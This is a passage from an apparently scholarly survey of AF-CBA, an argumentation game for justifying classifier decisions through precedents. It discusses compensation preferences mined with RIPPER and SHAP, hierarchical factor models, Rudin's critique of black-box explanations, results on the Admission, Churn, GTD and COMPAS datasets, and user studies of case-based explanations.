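The Belfast condition can also support an empty compensation. An expert might say that in Belfast in 1969, a low number of casualties and a sophisticated weapon do not count against terrorism at all. In the basic game, PRO can ignore such differences without explanation. Here the user learns why an expert considers them irrelevant and can check whether the incident took place in Belfast in that year.

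The conditions apply only to the focus case, so they cannot reflect how far it differs from the precedent. If the focus case had six casualties instead of ten, it would still meet the threshold of four. Just one more casualty than in the precedent would then compensate for the change from a simple weapon to a sophisticated one. Van Woerkom and colleagues found this weakness in the original compensation rules, and a condition on the difference between the two cases would fix it.

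### Exceptions and conflicting experts

An expert may think that casualties outweigh the weapon in most incidents, but not when the weapon is extremely sophisticated. The analyst could add this exception to the conditions of the preference, but Peters and colleagues suggest that a separate argument attacking the preference is more informative. Another argument can then attack the exception, for instance on the grounds that an incident with at least 30 casualties is probably terrorism whatever the weapon.

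With the same precedent as before, three incidents show how this works:

| Casualties | Weapon sophistication | Arguments that apply | Do casualties compensate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | high | the preference | yes |
| 10 | extremely high | the preference and the exception | no |
| 35 | extremely high | the preference, the exception and the exception to it | yes |

For the incident with 35 casualties, the exception to the exception defends the preference, so PRO can use it.

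Experts can also disagree about a preference as a whole. In one example, an expert with long experience denies that casualties outweigh the weapon. A second expert replies with a statistical analysis that found casualties to matter more even when the weapon was extremely sophisticated. The statistical argument is accepted because no other argument attacks it. If the two experts' arguments attacked each other, neither would be in the grounded extension, and PRO could not use the preference. Whoever specifies the attacks therefore still decides which expert prevails, but the user can see that the experts disagreed.

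The program evaluates this second framework before the main game begins, and PRO may make only the compensation moves whose supporting arguments are in the grounded extension. OPP still cannot attack a compensation during the game, but an expert's objection can now remove it beforehand. PRO can therefore lose, unless the analyst adds preferences that allow every empty compensation. Peters and colleagues note that the game could also be used to predict outcomes if empty compensations were excluded, and they tested this use in 2026.

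### Mining preferences from the classifier

Experts may not have written down their preferences in a usable form, so the 2025 paper describes how a program can propose some. The program uses a rule learner to find the conditions and the black box to estimate how much each feature matters.

The rule learner is RIPPER (Repeated Incremental Pruning to Produce Error Reduction), which learns if-then rules one at a time. It looks for a rule that covers many examples of one outcome and few of the other. It prunes the rule to keep it from fitting chance patterns, sets aside the examples the rule covers, and repeats with the rest. The resulting set of rules is usually shorter than a decision tree. The mining method uses only the "if" part of each rule, which becomes the condition of a preference.

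The importance of each feature comes from SHAP, a method that divides a single output of a classifier among the features. Suppose a classifier gives incidents, on average, a 5% chance of being suicide attacks. Knowing only that an incident was a bombing raises the estimate to 9%, knowing only that it happened in 2014 raises it to 7%, and knowing both raises it to 15%. The bombing adds four percentage points if it is considered first and eight if it is considered second, so its score is the average, six. The year adds two points if considered first and six if considered second, so its score is four. The two scores add up to the ten-point rise from 5% to 15%.

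With more features, SHAP averages over all the orders in which they could be added. If *n* is the number of features and *v*(*S*) is the classifier's expected output when only the features in *S* are known, the score of feature *d* is

*φ*(*d*) = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*d*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum covers every set *S* of features that does not contain *d*.

For each rule, the program takes all the cases that meet the rule's conditions and squares each feature's SHAP score in each case. The importance *I*(*D*) of a set of features is the sum of their squared scores, averaged over these cases. The program then compares sets that have no features in common and records the preference *D*_w ≺ *D*_b if

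(*I*(*D*_b) − *I*(*D*_w)) / *I*(*D*_w) > *δ*.

If the scores above were typical, the squares would be 36 for the bombing and 16 for the year, with a relative difference of 1.25. The program would record {year} ≺ {bombing} with *δ* = 1 but not with *δ* = 2. Squaring raises the relative difference from 0.5 to 1.25, so a high value of *δ* is less strict than it looks.

Adding up scores can overstate the importance of features that overlap. The numbers of people killed and wounded, for example, both reflect the size of an attack. A third scheme therefore attacks a preference if two features in *D*_b have a correlation above a threshold *ε*. The formula does not check *D*_w, which is reasonable, because overstating the importance of *D*_w only makes the preference harder to establish. But because *ε* is positive, the formula misses features with a strong negative correlation.

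SHAP scores are also not quite what a compensation needs, because they measure how far a feature moves the output from the average, whereas the players argue about the difference between two particular cases. Two incidents from 2013 and 2014 may both get a high score for the year because suicide attacks were unusually common at the time, even if the one-year difference between them does not matter. Squaring also removes the sign, so a feature counts as important even if it moved the output away from the outcome PRO is defending.

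### Suicide attacks in the Global Terrorism Database

The Global Terrorism Database records terrorist incidents around the world from 1970 to 2017, and Peters and colleagues used those after 1997. The task was to predict whether an incident was a suicide attack. A classifier could not learn from the database to tell terrorism from other violence, because every incident in it counts as terrorism. The authorities may need to know soon after an incident whether it was a suicide attack, to judge whether a second attack is likely. Peters and colleagues therefore limited the features to numerical data and the type of attack, which are likely to be known early.

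The black box was a gradient boosting classifier, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. It had an accuracy of 98% and an F1 score of 0.80. The F1 score is more informative because suicide attacks are a small share of all incidents.

Peters and colleagues ran RIPPER five times on different parts of the data and discarded rules that appeared only once, which left 56 stable rules. One of them predicts a suicide attack if the incident was a bombing in 2013 or 2014 with fewer than two perpetrators. Under this condition, the program found a preference for the number of terrorists killed and the year, with an importance score of 5.85, over the number of people wounded and the amount of ransom, with a score of 0.34. The relative difference is about 16.

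The number of terrorists killed is understandably important, since the attacker usually dies in a suicide attack, but the year is harder to accept as a reason. If later years count towards suicide attacks, PRO could use this preference to claim that one more dead attacker and a date one year later outweigh any difference in the number of wounded and the ransom, so an expert would probably want to add a condition.

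There were up to 115,192 distinct preferences, and the total ran into the millions when a preference was counted once for each rule that produced it. These numbers are too large for the limits given in the paper, which are the eight most important features and at most three features in a set. Those limits allow only 3,052 ordered pairs of sets, so the program must have compared more than eight features.

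Raising *δ* from 0.5 to 5 reduced the number of preferences but hardly changed their size. Peters and colleagues consider small sets more useful because they apply more widely and are easier to understand. Most sets must have had three features, since the chart shows averages above 2.5 with a maximum of three, although Peters and colleagues write that most had two. The sizes were similar with *ε* at 0.3 and at 0.7.

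The experiment shows that the method can produce preferences, but it did not test them in disputes, so we do not know how often PRO would find a suitable one. Two aspects of the method suggest that there would be gaps despite the many preferences mined. OPP must list every feature on which the focus case is worse, and no mined preference covers more than three features. RIPPER's rules also describe incidents that resemble suicide attacks, so many incidents that the classifier labels "not a suicide attack" will probably meet none of the conditions.

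Peters and colleagues took the importance scores from the black box to tie the justification more closely to the model it defends. A claim about compensation therefore reflects how the classifier weighs the features, which the basic game does not show. But the user still has no independent reason to think the classifier weighs them correctly. If the Dutch tax authorities had mined preferences from their fraud model, they might have found that dual nationality outweighs a clean record, and PRO could have used this to defend flagging a family. The preference would have described the model accurately, but it would also have been a reason to stop using it. SHAP also has to run the classifier on many altered inputs, so people who can see only the classifier's past outputs cannot use this method.

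An expert could in principle remove bad preferences, but Peters and colleagues think it realistic to inspect only the 56 rules and the strongest preferences. Checking 115,192 preferences at one minute each would take about a year of full-time work. The alternative is to check only the preferences that appear in an actual justification. This is manageable, but the person checking may be a customer or a police officer who lacks the expertise to object.

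### Reasons from a hierarchy of factors

CATO's factor hierarchy is small enough for experts to review in full. It also supplies a different kind of reason. For example, security measures can take the place of a confidentiality agreement because both show an effort to keep the secret. Preferences can imitate this to some extent. Peters and colleagues suggest that if casualties can make up for the weapon and the weapon can make up for casualties, the two features may stand for the same underlying concept, which a hierarchy would name explicitly.

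Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Precedential Constraint*, build such a hierarchy into the result model, with the outcome at the top. Precedents can then settle intermediate questions as well as the outcome. A case base forces an abstract factor *p* in a new case if some precedent has *p* and meets two conditions:

1. Every factor for *p* in the precedent is also present or forced in the new case.
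2. Every factor against *p* that is present or forced in the new case is also in the precedent.

In one example, the plaintiff and the defendant had a confidential relationship and the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret, but nobody has yet decided whether the information was a trade secret. In a first precedent, the plaintiff won because there was a confidential relationship and the information was a trade secret. This precedent alone does not force a win in the new case, because the trade secret question is still open. In a second precedent, the court found that the information was a trade secret because of the plaintiff's efforts to keep it secret, even though it was not valuable and others already knew it or could get it. The second precedent therefore forces a finding of "trade secret" in the new case, and the first then forces a win for the plaintiff. This holds even if the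 plaintiff lost the second case for some other reason.

This lets a justification proceed in steps, each with its own precedent. But the definition only requires that suitable precedents exist, without identifying them. Van Woerkom and colleagues say a program would have to keep track of the precedents before it could present the steps as a dispute.

A new precedent can also undo an earlier result. Suppose that in the second precedent the information had not been known or available to others. If a third precedent then forces the conclusion that the information in the new case was known or available, the new case has a factor against "trade secret" that the second precedent lacks. The second precedent therefore no longer forces a conclusion in the new case, and the argument for the plaintiff fails. *Hierarchical models of precedential constraint* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2026)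 presents a later version of the theory in which adding precedents no longer has this effect.

The hierarchy also explains why some differences do not matter. In another example, the plaintiff in the precedent tried to keep the information secret but it was not valuable, while in the new case the information was valuable but the plaintiff did not try to keep it secret. Courts found a trade secret in both cases, so the difference lies below a factor that the two cases share, and PRO can dismiss it. This is legally odd, because a plaintiff normally has to show both value and efforts at secrecy. The example illustrates the risk that two facts under the same factor may not support it equally well.

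### Two children and an ice cream

In *Intermediate factors and precedential constraint*, Bench-Capon (2024) objects to hierarchical models because of this risk. The example comes from the philosophers Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty, who had developed a hierarchical version of the reason model. In the example, Jo and Jack want to be consistent about when their children, Max and Emma, can have ice cream.

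| | At home | At school | Ice cream? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | folded his clothes | was inattentive in class | yes, says Jo |
| Emma | made her bed | interrupted her teacher | Jack has to decide |

Folding clothes and making the bed both count as tidying the room, which counts as good behaviour at home. Being inattentive and interrupting the teacher both count as bad behaviour at school. Emma can argue that Jo has already ranked good behaviour at home above bad behaviour at school, so Jack has to give her ice cream too. If Jack compares only the basic facts, the two cases have nothing in common, so he is free to refuse.

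Bench-Capon thinks Jack is free. Jack may believe that interrupting a teacher is worse behaviour at school than being inattentive, because it disturbs the whole class. Jo did not decide whether making a bed outweighs interrupting. The general ranking would be safe only after decisions on every combination of good behaviour at home and bad behaviour at school, and by then the decisions on the basic facts would already settle every case. Bench-Capon concludes that intermediate factors are valuable for explaining a decision but should not determine what precedents require.

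Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, had defended the opposite view against an earlier version of this criticism. They argue that if we reduce a decision like Jo's to "folding clothes outweighs inattention", we lose the actual reason for it, that behaviour at home matters more. Bench-Capon had also objected that analysts created the intermediate factors in programs like CATO, and that these factors are not part of the law. Canavotto and Horty accept that this may be true of trade secret law, but they are interested in reasoning about norms in general.

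The reply by Prakken and van Woerkom, *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint*, has two parts. The first is that their model does not automatically oblige Jack to agree with Emma. If the description of her case contains only the basic facts, the conclusion that she tidied her room has to be derived from precedent. Max's case supports that conclusion only for children who folded their clothes, and Emma did not, so his case does not require that she get ice cream. It does so only if somebody has already recorded the intermediate decision that she tidied her room.

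This does not allow Jack to say that Emma's behaviour at school was worse than Max's. Prakken and van Woerkom therefore turn the intermediate factors into dimensions, so that a child can behave more or less well. They use whole numbers, although only the order matters:

| | Max | Emma |
|---|---|---|
| Tidied the room | 2 | 3 |
| Behaved at home | 2 | 3 |
| Behaved at school | 3 | not yet decided |
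| Ice cream | yes | not yet decided |

Max's case forces ice cream for Emma only if she scores at least 2 for her behaviour at home and the precedents force a score of at least 3 for her behaviour at school. She meets the first condition. To meet the second, she would have to be at least as good as Max on homework, attention and interruptions, but she interrupted her teacher and he did not. His case therefore does not force a score of 3, and Jack can refuse. If she had only been inattentive, like Max, his case would force both the score and the ice cream.

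They add that basic facts vary in strength too. A child can be more or less inattentive, and a bribe more or less serious. If varying strength were a reason to reject intermediate factors, it would also count against the flat comparison of basic facts that Bench-Capon prefers. The reply shows convincingly that a hierarchical model can represent differences in strength. But somebody has to supply the values, and Emma and Jack might disagree about whether a made bed is worth a 3. Prakken and van Woerkom leave open whether the model fits existing common law.

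The main obstacle to justifying a classifier's decisions with a hierarchy is the data. A training table usually contains only basic features and an outcome. The bank's file on Ali does not record whether he was a "reliable payer", or how reliable he was. To use a hierarchy in a dispute about Dora's loan, somebody would first have to draw it up and add the intermediate decisions to the past cases.

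### Reasons from social values

A hierarchy can place bribery and deception under the same heading, but a user may still ask why the law treats them alike. Prakken and Ratsma sketch how PRO could support its downplaying moves with arguments about social values, following Bench-Capon and Sartor's view that a difference between cases matters because of the values the law protects. For instance, PRO could argue that a bribe can substitute for a deception because both harm fair competition.

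In 2017, Matthias Grabmair implemented value-based reasoning for trade secret cases in a program called VJAP (Value Judgment-based Argumentative Prediction). As Peters and colleagues describe it, VJAP builds arguments about how the facts of a case affect values such as property, confidentiality and competition. It learns from past cases how much weight to give each effect and uses the arguments to predict who will win.

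These weights are numbers learned from data, like SHAP's importance scores, and a user may find them just as hard to assess. But VJAP learns its weights from decided cases, while SHAP scores come from the classifier whose output is in dispute. If the classifier gives a feature too much weight, the weights from decided cases can reveal this, unless the earlier decisions contain the same mistake.

Values are most useful when the decision is about what ought to happen, such as who should win a lawsuit or get a loan. Whether an incident was a suicide attack is a question of fact, so social values can't justify a claim by PRO that the number of dead attackers outweighs the number of wounded. The relevant reason is how often each accompanies a suicide attack.

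## Letting the dispute decide: AF-CBA as a classifier, and whether people can follow it

If PRO must give a reason for every compensation, PRO can lose. When PRO can win the game for one outcome and lose it for the other, the result can determine the outcome, so a classifier no longer has to supply it. Peters and colleagues tested this use of AF-CBA in August 2026, following a suggestion from critics of black boxes that researchers should improve interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes.

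### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin is one of these critics. Her main objection, discussed earlier with the trade secret game, is that a second model that explains a black box is either redundant or less accurate. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) also argues that such explanations can mislead people in other ways.

If the second model matches 90% of the black box's outputs, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user cannot tell which. Even a model that matches well may use different features from the black box. COMPAS, the commercial tool behind the data set of that name, predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a formula that included race and accused the tool of depending on race. Rudin replies that the tool may not use race at all, since age and criminal history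 correlate with race and could produce the same pattern.

An explanation can also look as good for a wrong output as for a right one. Some methods explain an image classifier by highlighting the parts of the picture it relies on. In one of Rudin's examples, the highlighting for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the highlighting for "transverse flute".

Rudin also denies that interpretable models are usually less accurate, at least when the data are tables with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. For predicting who will reoffend, three rules about age and past crimes are as accurate as COMPAS, which needs over 130 inputs. If people enter 1% of these inputs wrongly, more than half of defendants will have at least one error in their data. But a company can hardly charge for three rules, which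 Rudin sees as a major obstacle to replacing such tools.

Prakken and Ratsma reply that AF-CBA makes no predictions of its own, which deals with the worry about imperfect copies. The husky and flute examples are harder to answer, because AF-CBA could also justify both "plaintiff" and "defendant" for the same trade secret dispute. A user who sees only one of these justifications learns what it assumes, but not that the opposite output can also be justified.

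### A game for each outcome

To classify a new case, the program plays the game once for each outcome. PRO cites a best precedent for that outcome, and OPP attacks it as before. If OPP plays Worse, PRO must reply with better values that outweigh the worse ones according to an accepted preference. PRO can no longer use an empty compensation. If PRO has no reply, it tries the next best precedent and loses only when none is left.

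If PRO can win for only one outcome, the program predicts that outcome. If PRO can win for both or for neither, it predicts a default. Peters and colleagues use the more common outcome as the default because it minimises errors overall. They also mention other defaults, such as the presumption of innocence or the outcome whose worst consequences are easier to accept.

In the earlier example of Charlie, the phone customer, PRO can no longer defend "stay" with Alice's case, because doing so required an empty compensation. To defend "leave" with Bob's case, PRO would need a preference that ranks the missing gift above the event, the logins and the plan together. Without one, PRO loses again, and the program predicts "stay" because most customers stay. Peters and colleagues see some value in such a result, since the user learns from it that the precedents support neither decision.

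They tried two ways of deriving preferences. The conditional version mines them with if-then rules, as in their work on the terrorism database, so each preference holds only under certain conditions. The global version drops the rules and compares how important the features are across the whole case base. In both versions, one set of features outweighs another if it is more than three times as important. The importance scores come from a gradient boosting classifier, so the outcome still depends partly on a black box, as Peters and colleagues acknowledge.

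### The test on four data sets

Peters and colleagues compared both versions with a decision tree and a random forest. They used the data on 500 applicants to a master's programme (Admission) and samples of 7,000 phone customers (Churn), 7,000 terrorist incidents (GTD) and 7,000 American defendants (COMPAS). The task for GTD was again to recognise suicide attacks.

In all four data sets one outcome is much more common than the other, which makes accuracy misleading. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) corrects for this. Let *TP* and *TN* be the numbers of correct positive and negative answers, and *FP* and *FN* the numbers of wrong positive and negative answers. Then

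MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

The MCC is 1 if every answer is right, about 0 for guesses that ignore the features, and −1 if every answer is wrong. Suppose a university admitted 92 of 100 applicants and refused eight. A program that predicts "admitted" for everyone is right 92% of the time, but its MCC is 0 by convention. A program that identifies four of the eight refusals and wrongly predicts refusal for two admitted applicants is right only slightly more often, 94% of the time, but its MCC is 0.55.

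The table gives accuracy and MCC, averaged over five splits of the data. The first row follows from how common each outcome is.

| Method | Admission | Churn | GTD | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common outcome | 92% / 0 | 73% / 0 | 95% / 0 | 66% / 0 |
| Decision tree | 89% / 0.28 | 73% / 0.31 | 98% / 0.80 | 64% / 0.18 |
| Random forest | 92% / 0.27 | 79% / 0.44 | 98% / 0.82 | 66% / 0.22 |
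| AF-CBA, conditional | 92% / 0.46 | 77% / 0.36 | 95% / 0.38 | 67% / 0.15 |
| AF-CBA, global | 93% / 0.51 | 76% / 0.27 | 95% / 0.20 | 66% / 0.07 |

Peters and colleagues call AF-CBA's accuracy somewhat comparable to its rivals' on three of the four data sets. But on GTD, AF-CBA is no more accurate than a program that never predicts a suicide attack, and on COMPAS it is at most one point better than always predicting the more common outcome. The decision tree's MCC on GTD is more than twice that of either version of AF-CBA.

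AF-CBA did best on the applicants, but this result is fragile because the data contain only 39 refusals. Peters and colleagues also tested every method on a fifth of the data that they had held back. The order reversed on these 100 applicants, about eight of whom were refused. The tree scored 0.59, the forest 0.55 and the two versions of AF-CBA 0.43 and 0.46. On the held-back GTD incidents, the conditional version fell from 0.38 to 0.11. The results for phone customers were more stable, with the conditional version beating the tree and losing to the forest in both tests.

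### Cases that only one side can win

A poor score could come from the game or from the default. The next table shows how often PRO could win for one outcome, for both, or for neither.

| Share of cases | Admission | Churn | GTD | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome only, conditional | 86% | 71% | 76% | 14% |
| Both outcomes, conditional | 12% | 16% | 12% | 86% |
| Neither, conditional | 2% | 13% | 12% | 0% |
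| One outcome only, global | 75% | 19% | 75% | 3% |
| Both outcomes, global | 25% | 81% | 25% | 97% |

For COMPAS, the default decides at least 86% of the cases, so we can learn little about the disputes from the scores. The scores are more useful for judging AF-CBA in its original role of justifying a classifier's decisions. Even without empty compensations, PRO can defend both "will reoffend" and "will not reoffend" for most defendants, so requiring a reason for each compensation does not stop the game from justifying opposite outputs.

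Peters and colleagues then scored all the methods only on the cases that PRO could win for one outcome. The table uses the conditional version and shows how each MCC changed when they left out the other cases.

| Method | Admission | Churn | GTD | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.31 → 0.36 | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.18 → 0.25 |
| Random forest | 0.27 → 0.32 | 0.44 → 0.48 | 0.82 → 0.80 | 0.22 → 0.36 |
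| AF-CBA | 0.46 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.50 | 0.38 → 0.65 | 0.15 → 0.43 |

AF-CBA now has the highest score on every dataset except GTD. Peters and colleagues take this to suggest that when only one side can win, that side's outcome is correct more often than the other methods' predictions.

However, the game selected these cases, and some of them are easier. The random forest's score on COMPAS also rose on them, from 0.22 to 0.36, without retraining. A fair comparison would let the forest abstain too, by answering only for the 14% of defendants on whom its trees agree most. Peters and colleagues did not run this comparison, and I expect it would narrow AF-CBA's lead or reverse it. AF-CBA also did not lead on every dataset. On the selected cases among the held-out applicants, it scored 0.52, while the tree and the forest both scored 0.64. Among the phone customers, it tied with the forest at 0.49.

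For the 71% of customers whose disputes only one side can win, AF-CBA was as accurate as the forest, at 82%. Peters and colleagues propose letting AF-CBA decide such cases and leaving the others to a more accurate classifier, whose outputs AF-CBA can justify as before. A phone company that did this would lose almost no accuracy, and for most customers the dispute it showed would be the actual basis of the prediction. With COMPAS, the dispute would be the basis for only one defendant in seven.

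### Small disputes and large trees

Peters and colleagues also compared the disputes with the decision trees by size, a rough measure of how hard each is to read.

| | Admission | Churn | GTD | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree: average number of tests per case | 4.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 14.6 |
| Decision tree: leaves | 38 | 1,091 | 118 | 1,993 |
| AF-CBA, conditional: average depth of a dispute | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
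| AF-CBA, conditional: average number of branches | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 71.9 |

They conclude that the disputes are less complex and so arguably easier to interpret. But each dispute concerns one case, while a decision tree covers all of them. To see why the tree refused an applicant, a reader follows one path of about five tests, each on one feature. A single citation in a dispute compares two applicants on every feature. To understand the AF-CBA classifier as a whole, a reader would need the entire case base, the preferences and the model that produced them.

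The trees are also larger than they need to be. Peters and colleagues used standard software with its default settings, which keep splitting a tree until it can't separate the training cases any further. The COMPAS tree has almost 2,000 leaves for 5,600 training cases, or fewer than three cases per leaf on average. Analysts usually prune such trees, and Rudin's three rules suggest that a very small model would predict reoffending about as well.

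The average depths also give some idea of how much the players argued. A dispute has one move if OPP has no reply and three otherwise, so an average depth of 1.22 for applicants means that 11% of the disputes had three moves. PRO could win for both outcomes in the same share of these cases. The two shares also match on the other data sets, at 20% for Churn, 17% for GTD and 86% for COMPAS.

The simplest explanation is that whenever only one side could win, a precedent forced the outcome and nobody had to compensate for anything. If so, the good scores on those cases come from *a fortiori* reasoning and not from the mined preferences. This is an inference from averages, since Peters and colleagues do not report how many outcomes were forced. It also fits poorly with van Woerkom and colleagues' finding that precedents forced the outcome for only 14% of phone customers. Differences in data preparation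 would have to explain the gap.

### Who is fit to drive?

In *An Application of Case-Based reasoning to Decision-Making in Dutch Administrative Law*, Nouwens, Borg and Prakken tested forced outcomes on real decisions. The Dutch Central Office of Driving Certification decides whether people are healthy enough to drive. Clear rules settle many applications, and medical experts decide the rest. The office is reluctant to use machine learning for these harder cases because transparency is government policy.

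The data contained 30,584 past decisions with 123 usable dimensions, such as eyesight on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers took the tendencies from correlations, and an expert at the office corrected those that looked wrong. Almost half of the cases contained free text, which has no natural order, so no precedent could force an outcome in those cases.

They compared forced outcomes with a simpler method that copies the decision in the most similar past case. This method ignores tendencies and adds up the differences between two cases' entries. An entry that only one case has counts as a difference of 1, and two different texts count as 0.75. Numbers and dates count for more the further apart they are.

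| Method | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Forced outcome, otherwise "fit to drive" | 69.6% |
| Forced outcome, otherwise "not fit to drive" | 63.9% |
| Most similar case | 91.8% |
| Forced outcome, otherwise most similar case | 91.2% |

The abstract calls the combined method in the last row the most accurate, but in the results it comes slightly behind similarity alone.

In the published counts, precedents forced exactly one outcome in 2,926 of the 7,630 test cases (38%), and this outcome was correct in 2,742 of them (93.7%). This figure isn't directly comparable with the 91.8% for similarity, because it again covers only the cases that forcing selected. Similarity, the cruder method, did better on those same cases. The combined method differs from similarity only on these 2,926 cases and made 43 more mistakes overall, so similarity must have been right on about 2,785 of them, or 95.2%.

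Nouwens and colleagues mainly blame contradictions in the data. In the part of the case base where forcing could apply, only 54.5% of the cases were consistent. In some others, the experts found that a tendency was wrong after all. The office's staff still valued the contradictions for showing where colleagues had decided similar cases differently and where practice had changed. The similarity method cannot show this, because it has no information about which values count in a driver's favour.

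Nouwens and colleagues also argue that high accuracy supports a method of argument only if the program has the same knowledge as the experts and reasons as they do, and if different experts would decide alike. The contradictions suggest that the experts do not always decide alike. The researchers rule out fully automatic decisions but think a tool to assist the experts may be feasible.

### Keeping an analyst in the loop

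The Dutch police have worked on such a tool for recognising fraudulent web shops. Odekerken and Bex's *Towards Transparent Human-in-the-Loop* describes a program that combines argumentation with legal case-based reasoning and can explain its decisions at several levels of detail. It points out which factors an analyst should check because correcting them might change the decision. The analyst can also add new factors. This addresses another of Rudin's complaints, that people find it hard to combine a black box's output with facts not in the database.

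Some facts are often missing when an analyst first looks at a case. Odekerken, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases*, ask when the missing facts matter. A case is stable if no further information could change whether the precedents force an outcome or which outcome they force. If a case is not stable, the program looks for the values an analyst would have to rule out to make it stable.

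Suppose a new loan applicant earns €45,000, owes €5,000 and has never missed a payment, but the bank does not know whether there is a guarantor. If Ali and Bea are the only precedents, Ali's case forces a grant either way, because Ali got his loan without one. The applicant's case is therefore stable, and the bank need not ask about a guarantor. If the bank instead does not know how much the applicant owes, the applicant's case is not stable. Ali's case forces a grant if the debt is at most €10,000 but not if it is higher, so the bank should find out the amount.

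The 2023 paper provides efficient algorithms for these checks. *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete information for human-in-the-loop decision support* also allows for gaps in the precedents. Such a tool sends any case with no forced outcome to a person, so it does not need a default. At the driving office, the experts would have had to decide about 62% of the test cases.

### How people respond to precedents

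All of this assumes that people can follow a dispute and use it. Peters and colleagues were still calling for a systematic user study in August 2026. Other researchers have tested explanations that share some parts with an AF-CBA dispute.

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked people in Britain about fictional automated decisions on matters such as loans and car insurance. Every decision went against the person concerned. The researchers compared four styles of explanation:

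- how much each feature contributed to the decision;
- how much each feature would have to change to reverse it;
- statistics about people of the same age, sex or occupation;
- one similar case from the past.

In one experiment, 65 people saw all four explanation styles for the same decision. They rated the process as less fair and the factors as less appropriate when the explanation presented a similar case than when it described how to reverse the decision. These differences largely disappeared in a larger experiment, in which 325 people each saw only one style or no explanation.

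The explanations also gave only the similar case, which is just the opening move of a dispute. One explanation compares Sarah, who did not qualify for the cheapest car insurance, with a similar driver called Claire who later had an accident. But Claire drove more than Sarah each month (850 miles against 800) and did more of her driving at night (25% against 20%). In AF-CBA, OPP would point out both differences, and PRO would have to name something that makes up for them. Some participants thought of such objections themselves. One remarked that there might have been "other influencing factors" in the earlier case. The explanation did not address this, so the low ratings may not apply to a full dispute.

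Prakken and Ratsma suggest that people may have judged the case-based decisions less just because they understood them better. The study asked people whether they understood the process, but did not test whether they did. In the larger experiment, those who felt they understood it tended to rate it as fairer, with a correlation of 0.40. This counts mildly against the suggestion, but people may be wrong about how well they understood.

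### Showing the counterexample

In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson studied how to present a precedent. Their program predicted whether somebody leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, using facts such as the person's sex and how much they had drunk. The case base held 85 real pub visits. Each of the 89 participants saw twelve predictions and rated each explanation on a scale from 1 to 5. Every explanation included the most similar past case, either alone or with a table of similarities and differences, the same comparison in words, or the most similar case with the opposite outcome.

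Compared with the version that had a table, adding the opposite case made participants rate the explanation as less informative and less convincing, and trust the program less, by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points on each question. The researchers had expected the opposite case to help, because it shows how far the first precedent applies.

This matters for AF-CBA because OPP cites cases with the opposite outcome. The study showed the opposite case without a reply, whereas PRO always has a reply in a winning strategy. It is unclear whether the Transformed move would reassure anyone, since PRO uses it to answer a real case with an imaginary one.

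Lower trust may also have been appropriate. The researchers chose the twelve cases so that the program would be wrong on about half of them, without telling the participants. A display that makes people trust such a program less could be the better one. The ratings depended on whether the prediction was correct, and the results suggest that wrong predictions scored lower, although Gates and colleagues do not regard this as settled. Nine in ten participants had a background in science or technology, and most people know something about drinking, so experts on a harder subject might make better use of a counterexample.

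### Doctors and their colleagues

*A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025) surveyed eight doctors who specialise in epilepsy and related disorders. The doctors read descriptions of ten real patients who had briefly lost consciousness and saw arguments for one of three diagnoses. A program produced the arguments by filling in templates with features that mattered to its prediction. One kind of argument listed two features that supported the diagnosis, another described what would have led to a different diagnosis, and a third gave reasons for ruling out the alternatives. None of the arguments cited earlier patients.

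The doctors found the simple list the clearest and most plausible, but most would not use any of the arguments to explain a case to a colleague. In interviews, they said nobody had told them how reliable the program was. They also disliked getting the same kind of argument for every patient, because a difficult case needs a fuller explanation than an easy one.

AF-CBA would partly meet this last complaint, since its disputes are longer when the precedents leave more to argue about. The doctors' own explanations are also encouraging for case-based methods. The doctors most often called the patient a typical example of the diagnosis, which compares the patient with others, though not with one in particular. They also often ruled out other diagnoses, yet they gave low ratings to the program's arguments of that kind, so the form of an argument evidently matters less than whether its content fits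 the patient.

### Can people build the arguments?

Somebody also has to supply the preferences and exceptions that make compensations convincing. Scheffers, in *Creating an argumentation-based system for fraud detection in law enforcement*, observed five researchers in AI and law as they tried to write rules for recognising online fraud. They had about 75 minutes and worked from the Dutch law on fraud and examples from a consumer forum. Their program used rules, exceptions and priorities between rules, but no precedents. Two researchers used ChatGPT, and three worked without a language model.

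The first group could not easily see which arguments their rules would produce or which would attack each other. They made better progress once they drew the arguments on paper. They also did not know how much evidence should be enough. For example, an offer that is too good to be true makes fraud more likely without proving it. The group wanted to attach numbers to such signs, but the program did not allow it. The second group started faster, but ChatGPT's rules fitted the example cases too closely to be useful for other cases.

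The groups also interpreted the same law differently. The law requires both an intention to benefit unlawfully and some form of deception, such as a false name. The first group treated these as separate conditions, while the second treated deception as one way of benefiting unlawfully, which Scheffers considers a misreading. None of the five participants was an expert on fraud, but all worked in the field that developed these methods. If they had to draw the attacks before they could follow them, a loan applicant who sees a finished dispute for the first time will probably need help too.

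A user study of AF-CBA should therefore test whether a tidy defence leads people to trust wrong outputs, as well as asking whether they like the disputes. The study could show people disputes for correct and incorrect outputs and count how many of the incorrect outputs they reject. Some participants could also see the best dispute for the opposite outcome, which would exist for most of the defendants in COMPAS.

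## Welfare benefits: right outcomes for the wrong reasons

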